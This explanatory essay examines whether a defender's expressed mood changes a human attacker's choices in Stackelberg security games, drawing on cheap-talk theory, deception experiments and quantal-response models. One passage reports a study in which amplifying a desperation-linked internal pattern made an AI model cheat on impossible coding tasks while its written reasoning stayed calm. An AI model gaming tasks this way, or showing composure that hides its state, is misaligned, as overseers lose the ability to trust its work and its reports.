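# Whether a defender's expressed mood changes a human attacker's choices in a security game, and what this predicts for AI systems that express emotion

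## The security game and the question about mood

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of guarding. The defender has fewer guards than places to protect, so she posts them at random according to a plan. The attacker learns the plan, then picks one place to strike. Such leader-and-follower models began in economics, in the study of markets with few sellers and of the advantage of moving first (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, *Pure or Unstable*, 2026). They are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, and security papers such as *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025) still cite his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*.

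Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used them to assign armed marshals to flights, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues describe in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011). The US Coast Guard has used them too, according to Kim, Choo and colleagues in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026), who put the savings to the US government at over $100 million.

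Defenders can also express moods. A guard can taunt an intruder or wish him luck, and neither remark changes which doors are guarded. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* (2018) examined whether such displays can still change what a human attacker does, with a humanoid robot as the defender. Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019) returned to the question in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a change, which in turn depends on the rules of the game.

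### Rules and payoffs

The targets are the places that need guarding. Korzhyk and colleagues assign four payoffs to each target, one for the defender and one for the attacker if it is attacked while guarded, and one for each if it is attacked while unguarded. The only constraint is that a guard must raise the defender's payoff and lower the attacker's. The systems used at airports do not assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain exactly equals the defender's loss, because an attacker may value the propaganda from striking a target that matters little to the defender.

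For the attacker, the two numbers are a reward R, which he wins at an empty target, and a penalty of size P, which he pays if a guard is there. Coverage, written x, is the probability that a guard stands at the target. His expected payoff from striking it is

U = (1 − x)R − xP

He works out U for every target and attacks the one where it is highest, which is his best response. If several targets tie for highest, attacking any of them is a best response.

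Commitment means that the defender binds herself to her coverage before the attacker moves, and that he can rely on it. This can help her a lot, as Korzhyk and colleagues show with a small example from outside security. A leader chooses between a and b, and a follower chooses between c and d. Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one point more from a than from b. If both move at once, she therefore plays a, he plays c, and she gets 1 point. If she instead commits to choosing between a and b with a fair coin toss, and he knows this, c and d are equally good for him. If he then chooses d, she gets 2.5 points on average.

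The example relies on the attacker choosing d when c would have been just as good for him. The standard solution to security games, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, makes the same assumption. It is the defender's best commitment when the attacker best-responds and breaks ties in her favour.

Apart from ties, the attacker needs to know only the coverage and his own payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender's payoffs are of no use to him, because her plan is already fixed and he can see it. Kim and colleagues describe a further assumption common in this literature, that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is protected. So the formula doesn't include the defender's mood, and U is the same whether she is furious or cheerful.

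Not every real attacker has seen the defender's plan. Some will not take the trouble to watch the guards, and others cannot because the officers work undercover. These attackers can learn more from the defender's manner than those who have seen the plan.

### Three gates and one guard

In an example with three gates and one guard, the guard under the first plan in the table is at gate 1 half the time and at each of the other two gates a quarter of the time.

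| Gate | Reward R | Penalty P | Coverage, first plan | U, first plan | Coverage, best plan | U, best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.51 |

Against the first plan, gate 1 is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the attacker, gate 2 is worth 2 and gate 3 is worth 1. His only best response is to attack gate 1. If the game is zero-sum, the defender loses 2.5 on average.

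She can do better. Gate 3 has more coverage than it needs, since the attacker would not go there even if she thinned it somewhat, and the spare time would be more useful at gate 1. She should keep moving coverage toward whichever gate is currently most attractive until no gate stands out. At that point all three are worth the same amount, call it v. Setting U equal to v and solving for coverage gives x = (R − v)/(R + P) at each gate. One guard means the three coverages add up to 1:

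(10 − v)/15 + (4 − v)/8 + (2 − v)/4 = 1

The solution is v = 80/53, or about 1.51, and the coverages are about 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. This cuts the defender's expected loss by almost exactly one point with no extra staff.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that when each guard can stand at any single target, the defender's only optimal plan has this form, barring an unusual coincidence in the attacker's payoffs. The formula contains only the attacker's rewards and penalties, so the best coverage is the same whether or not the game is zero-sum. The plan is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who moves without seeing it.

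### Kinds of message

A display of mood is a message of some sort, and game theorists sort messages by what stands behind them.

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that such talk has no direct effect on payoffs but affects them indirectly, through how people respond to it. In their example, a job applicant tells an employer how able she is. She would be miserable in a post that did not suit her ability, so she has no reason to lie, and the employer believes her.

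A costly signal is believable because of what it costs to send. In Michael Spence's classic case, an able candidate gets an education that a less able one would not find worth the trouble. The boundary between costly signals and cheap talk can be a matter of degree. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses a number k to measure the speaker's cost of lying, so that messages are cheap talk when k = 0 and costly signals when k is above zero. Whether an expressed mood is cheap talk or a costly signal therefore depends on who expresses it. A human guard with an empty guardhouse behind him may find it hard to sound relaxed, so his calm is some evidence that the guardhouse is not empty, whereas a synthetic voice can sound relaxed without any difficulty.

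In persuasion with commitment, the sender fixes a rule in advance for which signal to send in which circumstances. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. With a perfectly accurate investigation, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor, who must report the result honestly, gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. An incriminated defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this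 even though she knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, because acquitting them would serve her no better.

According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), a sender who can commit in this kind of persuasion always gets a payoff at least as high as in any cheap-talk equilibrium.

The defender in a security game commits to a guarding plan, but the rules do not bind her to any pattern of moods. The plan also fixes only the odds that each gate is guarded. On a given night the guard stands at one gate, the defender may well know which, and her manner could give it away or be a bluff. If she bound herself to growl whenever the guard was at gate 1, and on a known share of other nights, her growl would be persuasion with commitment. Without such a rule it is cheap talk, unless growling has some downside for her.

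### Mood, emotion and expressed affect

Roth and colleagues define "affect" as a general term for emotions, moods, feelings and desires that may influence behaviour. They note that affective states vary in intensity and can be positive or negative.

Most academics treat mood and emotion as related but distinct, though they distinguish them differently from non-academics. Beedie, Terry and Lane (2005), in *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, asked 106 people outside academia for the difference and compared their answers with 65 academic contributions. The non-academics most often mentioned cause (65 per cent), followed by duration (40 per cent). The academics most often mentioned duration (62 per cent), followed by intentionality (41 per cent), meaning whether the state is about something in particular. According to Paul Ekman's *Mood vs. Emotion*, emotions last seconds to minutes, while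 moods can last for hours. The Open University's *Emotions and emotional disorders* says that moods can last for days, months or even years, and that some researchers use the two words interchangeably.

If the defender is angry at the attacker's approach to gate 1, the anger has an object, and the attacker might infer something about gate 1 from it. A generally foul mood has no object, so the attacker can infer less from it about any one gate. Ekman also holds that moods, unlike the universal emotions, have no facial expressions of their own. An attacker therefore has to infer the defender's mood from a series of particular displays that he sees or hears.

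"Expressed affect" means emotion or mood that someone or something shows in words, tone or face, whether or not there is any feeling behind it. The definition doesn't require feeling because it also has to cover AI systems. AI language models say that they are happy to help or sorry for a mistake, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that such expressions can differ from what is happening inside the model. When researchers artificially strengthened an internal pattern linked to desperation in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cheated more on impossible programming tasks, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed. The experiments leave open whether the model feels anything. An attacker in the security game doesn't need to know, because he can react only to the emotion the defender expresses.

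### What it would mean to shift a best response

The claim that mood shifts an attacker's best response could mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Mood might change which gate is optimal by changing the attacker's beliefs or how he values the outcomes. Against the first plan, gate 1 is worth half a point more to him than gate 2. If a taunt convinced him that gate 1 had a guard with probability 0.54 instead of 0.5, its value would fall to 1.9 and gate 2 would be the better choice. However, an attacker who fully trusts the announced odds, and infers nothing about tonight from the taunt, has no reason to make even this small change. Fear could also change how he values the outcomes. If it made every penalty weigh 50% more, gate 1 would be worth 1.25 and gate 2 would be worth 1.5. This second case is hard to classify because the attacker is still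 best-responding to payoffs that include his fear, but an experimenter who scores him on the posted payoffs will record a mistake.

Expressed mood could have a more modest effect by breaking ties. Against the defender's best plan, every gate is a best response for the attacker, so a passing remark could move him from one to another without lowering his payoff. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, call ties "a fundamentally recurring situation in security games", because algorithms that waste no coverage tend to produce them. In the zero-sum game, the switch doesn't harm the defender, because she loses 1.51 whichever gate he picks.

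Outside zero-sum games, the attacker's choice between equally good gates can greatly increase the defender's loss. Suppose she loses 1 from an unguarded strike at gate 1 or 2 but 20 at gate 3, where she keeps something only she values, and loses nothing from a guarded strike. Her best coverage has not changed. The attacker has no preference between gates 1 and 3, but her expected loss is about 0.43 if he picks gate 1 and about 17.5 if he picks gate 3. Bulinski and colleagues proved that this fragility is the normal case. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the defender's best commitment either involves no randomising or leaves the attacker another best response that is worse for her.

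The usual remedy is for the defender to break the tie herself. If she moves one percentage point of coverage from gate 1 to the other gates, gate 1 becomes worth 1.66 to the attacker and the others at most 1.51, and her own loss at gate 1 barely rises. This does not always work. Air marshals have to fly whole tours, so a planner cannot reduce coverage of one flight without affecting others. Guo and colleagues construct a game with similar constraints in which the defender's payoff in the strong equilibrium is −1/3, but the best she can actually induce with any nearby plan is close to −2/3. In such games, the defender's payoff depends heavily on how the attacker breaks ties, and mood is one possible influence on that choice.

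The remaining possibility is that mood changes how often the attacker follows his ranking of the gates, but not the ranking itself. Against the first plan, an attacker so rattled that he picks a gate at random averages 1.83 points instead of 2.5, so in a zero-sum game the defender loses two thirds of a point less. Against the best plan, picking at random makes no difference, because every gate gives the attacker the same average score.

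There are three views of how a defender's mood affects an attacker's choices. The first is that her mood is empty talk. She can express any mood without penalty or commitment, so an attacker who knows the coverage should ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and nobody heeds them. The second is that her mood changes how reliably he picks the better gates, which researchers measure with a model called quantal response. The third is that he treats her emotion as information about what she knows or wants, or as a threat about what she will do, and reassesses the gates accordingly.

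## The view that a defender's mood is empty talk

Suppose the defender has committed to her coverage and announced it, the attacker believes her, and she then snarls at him through a loudspeaker. The snarl changes neither the payoffs nor the coverage, so each gate is worth as much to him as before, and his best responses are the same. A taunt, a kind word or silence would also leave them unchanged.

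This argument has a gap, because coverage gives only the odds that a gate is guarded, and the defender may know where the guard is tonight. If she snarls more often when gate 1 is empty, an attacker who knows that gate 1 is guarded half the time can still learn something from a snarl. So the argument holds only if her mood is unrelated to where the guard is. A message recorded before the guard drew his post would meet that condition. The mood of a defender who knows where the guard is might not, so the case for ignoring it has to rest on her incentives. The argument from incentives also applies to attackers who never learned the coverage.

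### A defender who always wants him to go away

Suppose an attacker faces a single gate with a reward of 4 and a penalty of 4. He will strike if he thinks the chance of a guard is below 50 per cent, and he thinks it is 40 per cent. The defender knows whether the guard is there, but she wants the attacker to leave either way.

If snarling made the attacker leave, the defender would snarl whether or not the gate was guarded. He learns nothing from a snarl he would hear in either case, so he still thinks the chance is 40 per cent, and he strikes.

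Having more moods to choose from doesn't help her. His estimates after hearing them must average 40 per cent, so at least one mood leaves him at 40 per cent or lower, and he strikes when he hears it. She would never use that mood if another kept him away. But if she drops it, his estimates after hearing the remaining moods must still average 40 per cent, so at least one of those also leads him to strike.

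*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a model of conflict in which one side tries to reassure the other. Every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more, so messages with no direct effect on payoffs cannot reveal the sender's type. In the one-round version, every stationary equilibrium is babbling, meaning that the messages carry no information. The paper also shows that some information gets through if sending a message lowers one type's payoff slightly more than another's. For example, a guard with an empty guardhouse might lose more by sounding relaxed than a guard with backup.

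In a zero-sum game, the defender wants the attacker to strike when the gate is guarded, because his penalty is her gain, and to stay away when it is unguarded. She would therefore like to seem inviting when the guard is there and frightening when he isn't. But if a frightening mood meant an unguarded gate, the attacker would strike whenever she expressed it, and she would want to switch moods. In equilibrium, he cannot expect to gain from paying attention to her mood, because she can always choose it without regard to where the guard is, which leaves him with what he would get without any message.

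### How much a slightly biased speaker can reveal

Not every speaker is so badly at odds with her listener. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the two partly agree, and most later work on cheap talk starts from their model. They found that the speaker divides the possible states of the world into intervals and reveals only which interval the true state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem itself was right.)

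People usually calculate with the "uniform quadratic" version. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of the experiments and the theory behind them, sets it out as follows. The state t is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The speaker knows t and the listener doesn't. The listener chooses an action a and loses (t − a)², so he wants a to equal t. The speaker loses (t + b − a)², so she wants a to be higher than t by a fixed amount b, her bias.

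A guard reporting to her own supervisor fits this well. Let t be how dangerous the night looks and a the number of reinforcements, both scaled from 0 to 1. The supervisor wants to match reinforcements to danger, and the guard always wants somewhat more. If he believed exact reports, a guard with a bias of 0.1 who saw a danger of 0.2 would report 0.3. Once he learned to discount her reports, she would learn to inflate them further.

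A vaguer message can survive. Suppose she only ever sounds calm or worried. The supervisor responds to each tone with the midpoint of the interval of dangers that produces it. At the boundary between the two intervals, the guard has to be indifferent between the two responses, or she would shift the boundary. If the boundary is at t₁, the responses are t₁/2 and (1 + t₁)/2, and her ideal, t₁ + b, must lie halfway between them:

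t₁ + b = (1 + 2t₁)/4, so t₁ = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. She gets 0.15 by sounding calm when the danger is below the boundary and 0.65 by sounding worried when it is above. When the danger is 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65.

The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more than two intervals, and it makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest N for which

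2N(N − 1)b < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven intervals. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two, because three would need 12 × 0.1 to be less than 1. Once the bias reaches 1/4, even two are impossible and only babbling remains. Blume and colleagues point out that babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, so the formula gives only an upper limit on what the guard will convey.

Tone of voice can therefore carry information between colleagues, even without words and when the speaker loses nothing by using it. The conflict between a defender and an attacker is much larger. A defender who wants the attacker gone in every state has reason to exaggerate by more than a tenth, so the reasoning about the single gate applies to her.

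### Ties

Payoffs determine which choices are best responses, and there may be more than one. In the three-gate example, if the defender follows her best plan and her mood is unrelated to where the guard is, the attacker can go to gate 1 when she sounds cheerful and gate 3 when she sounds angry, and both choices are still best responses.

This habit matters to her only outside zero-sum games, for instance when she has something at gate 3 that only she values. Then she has a reason to find out which mood sends people to gate 1 and to keep expressing it. But theory doesn't determine which mood that is. An attacker who went to gate 3 whenever she sounded cheerful would be just as rational. If he disliked her and knew what she valued, he could also hurt her without losing anything himself.

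If the defender breaks the tie by moving one percentage point of coverage away from gate 1, an attacker who still chooses another target because of her mood loses about 0.15 points. A perfectly rational attacker would never do this, but a real one may not notice such a small loss.

Experimenters can also misread the choices of players who are indifferent between their options. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, make this criticism of an earlier test of Crawford and Sobel's model by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji. In that test the state was 1, 2, 3 or 4, and so was the receiver's action. A receiver who ignores all messages is often indifferent between 2 and 3. If he chooses 2 on hearing "2" and 3 on hearing "3", then half the time he looks the same as a receiver who trusts every message. An experiment on mood that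 used the defender's optimal coverage would have the same flaw, because attackers would be indifferent between the gates, and those who changed gates with her mood might not be making a mistake. To detect mistakes, the experimenter has to give the gates different expected payoffs and count the points that attackers lose.

### Comparing gates

The proof that the defender cannot talk an attacker out of striking assumed a single gate. With several gates, she can say which are stronger than others, and that comparison can be credible even though she wants every gate to look strong.

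Suppose there are two gates, each with its own intruder. At each gate, the chance that the guards catch the intruder is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and only the defender knows the two values. She wants as few attempts as possible, whether or not they succeed. An intruder gains 6 if he succeeds and loses 4 if he is caught, so he will try if he thinks his chance of capture is below 0.6. If the defender says nothing, both intruders estimate that chance at 0.5 and try.

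Now she says that gate 1 is stronger tonight. If the intruders believe her, the estimates become 2/3 at gate 1 and 1/3 at gate 2, and only the intruder at gate 2 tries. If she had named gate 2 instead, only the intruder at gate 1 would have tried. Either statement cuts the number of attempts from two to one, so she has no reason to lie, and the intruders have no reason to doubt her.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), proved a general version of this. An expert whose preferences don't depend on the truth can always make some credible comparative statement, because exaggerating one thing means playing down another. But the statement doesn't always help the expert. If the reward at each gate were 4 and the penalty 6, an intruder would try only when he put his chance of capture below 0.4. Both intruders would stay away if the defender said nothing, but one would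 try if she made the same honest comparison. The comparison helps the expert when her preferences are "quasiconvex", which in this example roughly means she would rather have one gate look strong and the other weak than both look middling.

Lipnowski and Ravid, in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018), give a test for when such talk can persuade. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth will choose whichever message gives her the highest payoff, so all the messages she uses must give her the same payoff. They show that she can reach a payoff better than silence exactly when some way of releasing information would guarantee her at least that payoff after every message. In the two-gate case, the comparison guarantees at most one attempt, whichever gate she names. At the single gate with a 40 per cent chance of a guard, nothing can guarantee that the attacker leaves, because after at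 least one message he will still believe the chance is 40 per cent or lower.

These equilibria are fragile. If the defender minded attempts at gate 1 even slightly more than at gate 2, she would claim every night that gate 1 was the stronger. Intruders could allow for this if they knew exactly how much more she minded, but usually they would have to guess. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of the informative equilibria in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's class survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences.

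Security games have a worse problem. In the standard game, the truth about which gate is guarded matters to the defender, because a strike at an empty gate hurts her more than a strike at a guarded one. If she faces one attacker who is certain to strike somewhere, she would like to tell him that the empty gate is the stronger one. He knows this, so he learns nothing from her comparison of the gates.

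A mood is also poorly suited to comparing targets, because it isn't directed at anything in particular. Cheap talk about several targets is an exception to the view that talk is empty, but the exception applies mostly to words and to emotions aimed at something.

### What people do with costless messages

Laboratory subjects reveal more than they should according to equilibrium theory, and they believe more than they should as well.

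Cai and Wang had students, mostly UCLA undergraduates, play a simplified version of Crawford and Sobel's game over computer terminals. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and reported it to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most when the action matched the secret number, and the sender earned the most when the action exceeded it by an amount d. Both players knew d, and no two students played together more than once.

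The table gives the correlations in the most informative equilibrium and, after the slash, those that Cai and Wang observed.

| Gap d | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

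Down each column, people communicate less as their interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. The bottom row, where the gap is 4, is the relevant one for a defender and an attacker. Babbling is the only equilibrium there, so messages should mean nothing and the receiver should choose 5 every time, but only about half of the actions fell between 4 and 6.

The senders lied in that condition. When the message was "5", the secret number averaged 3.25, and in 44 per cent of cases it was 1. Because the lies were biased in a consistent direction, a shrewd receiver could have learned from them. The receivers trusted the messages too much and averaged 65.84 points, when they could have expected 71.59 by choosing 5 every time without reading the message. One session in this condition ran for 31 rounds, and Cai and Wang saw no sign that people learned to do better.

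Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication in Taiwan, where the same subjects played a five-number game and a simpler three-number game.

In Cai and Wang's game, the two sides share an interest in keeping the action from being wildly wrong. Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz removed that shared interest by using a constant-sum design, in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The sender knows which of two payoff tables is in force and names one of them, and the receiver decides whether to trust the message. In equilibrium, the sender tells the truth exactly half the time. *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* (2007) reports more truth-telling than that, all of it from the people who, as receivers, would pay to punish liars, while the other participants, taken together, played the equilibrium.

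In their follow-up, *Enjoy the Silence* (2009), 240 students in Maastricht played fifty rounds each, and senders could also pay a small fee to stay silent. In the basic game, 51.7 per cent of messages were true when silence cost 0.1 and 53.9 per cent when it cost 0.5, and only the second figure differs significantly from one half. Senders paid to stay silent about a tenth of the time, which a selfish sender would never do. In a second version, receivers could wipe out both players' earnings after seeing the outcome. They did so more than 42 per cent of the time after trusting a lie. After disbelieving the truth, which paid both players the same as trusting a lie, they did so only 18 or 4 per cent of the time, depending on the fee.

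Some people evidently dislike lying and being lied to. But when one side's gain was the other's loss, the extra honesty was only two to four percentage points. This is the closest laboratory case to a zero-sum security game, and the effect is much smaller than the correlations in Cai and Wang's table would suggest. An attacker who searched a defender's statements for leaked information would therefore probably find very little.

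Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment on deception also supports this view. According to Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, people lied more when they stood to gain more from the lie, and less when the listener would lose more. A defender has plenty to gain from misleading a burglar and probably cares little about his losses. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz also cite Matthias Sutter's objection that a true statement can also be a deception if the speaker expects the listener not to believe it.

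The largest effects of free messages come from promises. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired strangers in a game of trust. Player A could stay out, which gave each player $5, or come in and let player B decide the outcome. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die, which paid B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. A selfish B would never roll, so a sensible A would stay out, and a note from B beforehand should change nothing.

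When B could send a note, the share of As who came in rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44 to 67 per cent. When staying out paid $7, both shares were lower, but the note raised them by about as much. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a double-blind repeat gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the Bs were not just trying to look good to the experimenter.

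What B wrote mattered. Over both versions, 79 per cent of As came in after a promise, and 79 per cent of the Bs who promised went on to roll. The other Bs either left the sheet blank or wrote something that Charness and Dufwenberg classed as "empty talk". In those pairs, 37 per cent of As came in and 33 per cent of Bs rolled. In the sessions with no messages, the pooled figures were 39 and 34 per cent, so jokes and pleasantries seem to have worked about as well as sending no message. The comparison is imperfect because Bs chose whether to promise, and an A may have read the lack of a promise as a bad sign.

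Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt. People feel bad about disappointing expectations they have raised, and the Bs who rolled did believe that more was expected of them. If guilt is the cause, the effect should vanish between declared opponents. Their own example is poker, where players don't feel guilty about bluffing because nobody expects the truth.

### Why a lie can work on an enemy

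Equilibrium theory has trouble explaining why anyone would try to deceive an enemy with free messages, since the enemy should ignore them. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) examines this puzzle using the example of 1944, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy.

The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* assign simple payoffs to the case. The Allies gain 2 at an undefended Calais and 1 at an undefended Normandy, and lose 1 if they land where the Germans are waiting. The Germans' payoffs are the reverse. This is a security game with two gates, except that neither side sees the other's choice before moving, and the attacker, not the defender, sends the message. Under the coverage formula from the three-gate example, the Germans defend Calais with probability 0.6. If both sides are fully rational, the feint doesn't change that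 probability.

Crawford answers that people reason to different depths, an idea known as level-k thinking. The simplest speaker tells the truth, and the simplest listener believes it. A speaker one step up expects to be believed, so he lies. A listener one step further expects the lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests. Each level responds to the one below, and few people reach the higher levels. Crawford then adds some fully rational players who know the others exist. In some of the main cases, these players exploit the simpler ones without being fooled themselves.

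The same logic applies to a defender with one guard and two identical gates. If she stays silent, the guard catches the attacker half the time. Suppose 70 in 100 attackers believe what she says and the other 30 do the opposite. If she warns everyone away from the empty gate, the believers go to the guarded one, and the guard catches 70 per cent of attackers. Her advantage shrinks as more attackers do the opposite, and disappears when half of them do.

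Cai and Wang found that this scheme described their subjects fairly well. They could assign about three quarters of the subjects to a level, and the resulting mix, with some random error added, reproduced the observed correlations and payoffs. However, a model in which everyone has correct beliefs about the others but chooses with some error also fit well, so their data do not establish that the subjects were credulous.

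Blume and colleagues suggest that some listeners believe even an opponent because they formed the habit in ordinary life, where it usually helps to take people at their word.

### A mood that makes no claim

Nearly all of these effects depend on the message having content, and a mood expressed on its own has hardly any. Level-k reasoning starts from a literal meaning that a simple listener can believe, such as "There is a guard at gate 1." A growl might mean that the defender is confident and the gate is strong, or that she is rattled and the gate is weak. If 60 attackers in 100 read it the first way and 40 the second, most of the effect cancels out, and the defender may not know which reading is more common. Blume and colleagues hold that meaningful communication is impossible unless messages have a meaning from outside the game or have acquired one through repeated play. A growl does have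 some outside meaning, but it concerns the defender's temper, not the location of a guard.

Reluctance to lie should also matter less for moods than for statements. A defender who would hesitate to announce a guard who isn't there can sound cheerful at an unguarded gate without saying anything false, so her moods should reveal even less than her statements. She also promises nothing by expressing a mood, and in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, notes without promises did no better than silence.

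These results predict that mood will have no effect on an attacker who knows the coverage and has one gate that is clearly best. He should choose that gate as often after a taunt as after good wishes. If he doesn't know the coverage, mood may have a small effect, in whichever direction most people read it. That effect should be weaker than the effect of a plain statement about where the guard is. If the gates are tied, any effect of mood would be consistent with the view.

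These predictions, however, come from experiments that took emotion out. Cai and Wang let senders send only the words "The number I received is", followed by a number. Charness and Dufwenberg allowed free writing but ruled out face-to-face contact because they thought it would introduce too many uncontrolled effects. They also cite experiments in which talking face to face greatly increased cooperation.

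## The view that mood changes how well an attacker chooses

The case for ignoring mood depends on an attacker who knows what each gate is worth and always chooses the best one, but most people don't play that well. If an attacker makes mistakes, the defender's expressed mood might change how many he makes, or which ones, even when it gives no information about where the guard is.

A defender's display can change how well an attacker chooses in this way only if it changes how he feels and his feelings change how he chooses. *The Impact of Humanoid Affect Expression on Human Behavior* cites research on mood contagion, in which people who watch someone express an emotion come to feel something similar. Cui and John (2014), in *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, cite evidence that fear can make people avoid risk and anger can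 make them seek it. The effect of a snarl therefore depends on the attacker's reaction, since he should take more risks if he catches the defender's anger and fewer if it frightens him.

### Quantal response

The usual model of a fallible attacker is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. The attacker chooses better gates more often, but not always, and the more a mistake would cost him, the less often he makes it. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, write the probability that he attacks gate i as

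qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λUⱼ)

where U is a gate's expected payoff and the sum runs over all the gates. The parameter λ measures how sensitive he is to payoffs. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes ever closer to always choosing a best response.

Under the first plan in the three-gate example, the gates are worth 2.5, 2 and 1 points to the attacker. If λ is 0.76, the exponentials of λ times each value are 6.69, 4.57 and 2.14, which total 13.40. He goes to gate 1 about 50 per cent of the time, gate 2 about 34 per cent and gate 3 about 16 per cent. He averages 2.09 points, between the 2.5 of a perfect attacker and the 1.83 of one who picks at random.

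Only the differences in payoff between gates matter in this formula. Gate 1 is worth half a point more than gate 2, so he is 1.46 times as likely to choose gate 1 as gate 2 (e^(0.76 × 0.5) = 1.46), whatever gate 3 is worth. λ also depends on the unit of payoff, so writing the same payoffs in cents instead of dollars would divide it by 100.

Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.76 from people's choices in an earlier experiment. They used maximum likelihood, which picks the λ that makes the observed choices most probable. In this model, that λ makes the predicted average payoff equal the average expected payoff of the gates people chose, so the estimate in effect measures how many points people gave up. The choices of a later group of players gave an estimate of 0.55.

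The experiments used an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three guards protect eight gates. The player, who is playing for real money, sees the coverage, reward and penalty at every gate and then opens one.

A defender who expects quantal response can plan for it with a method that Yang and colleagues call BRQR, for "best response to quantal response". In the zero-sum version of the three-gate game, with λ at 0.76, BRQR would set coverage at about 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06. The defender then loses 1.42 on average, instead of 1.51 under the plan that makes all gates equal. She does better by leaving gate 3 almost unguarded, because there is little to win there and a noisy attacker will often go elsewhere. But if the attacker makes no mistakes, he will go to gate 3 every time and she will lose 1.76.

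Yang and colleagues tested several plans on at least 80 players each, with seven sets of payoffs. BRQR, which allows for noise in the attacker's choices, did significantly better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven. It also did better than a plan based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses about twice as keenly as gains. That difference was significant in all seven cases when the prospect-theory plan used textbook settings, and in six when it used settings fitted to players of this game.

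### A plan that needs no model of the attacker

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), Pita, John and colleagues doubted that a defender could know λ well enough to rely on it, since information about real attackers is sparse. Their method, MATCH, assumes that the attacker will choose his best gate, but if he doesn't, it limits the defender's extra loss to β times what he gives up. With β = 1, if he gives up half a point, she loses at most half a point more. Setting β to zero gives her the plan with the best worst case, and a very large β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

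In the experiment, 363 people played 8,823 games. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. Quantal response also predicted the players' choices badly, and a standard test of fit rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 cases.

A wrong value of λ alone could have explained this, so Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ for each of 15 games that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. With these values, BRQR still lost eight of the 15 games and won none, and the test now rejected its predictions in all 15.

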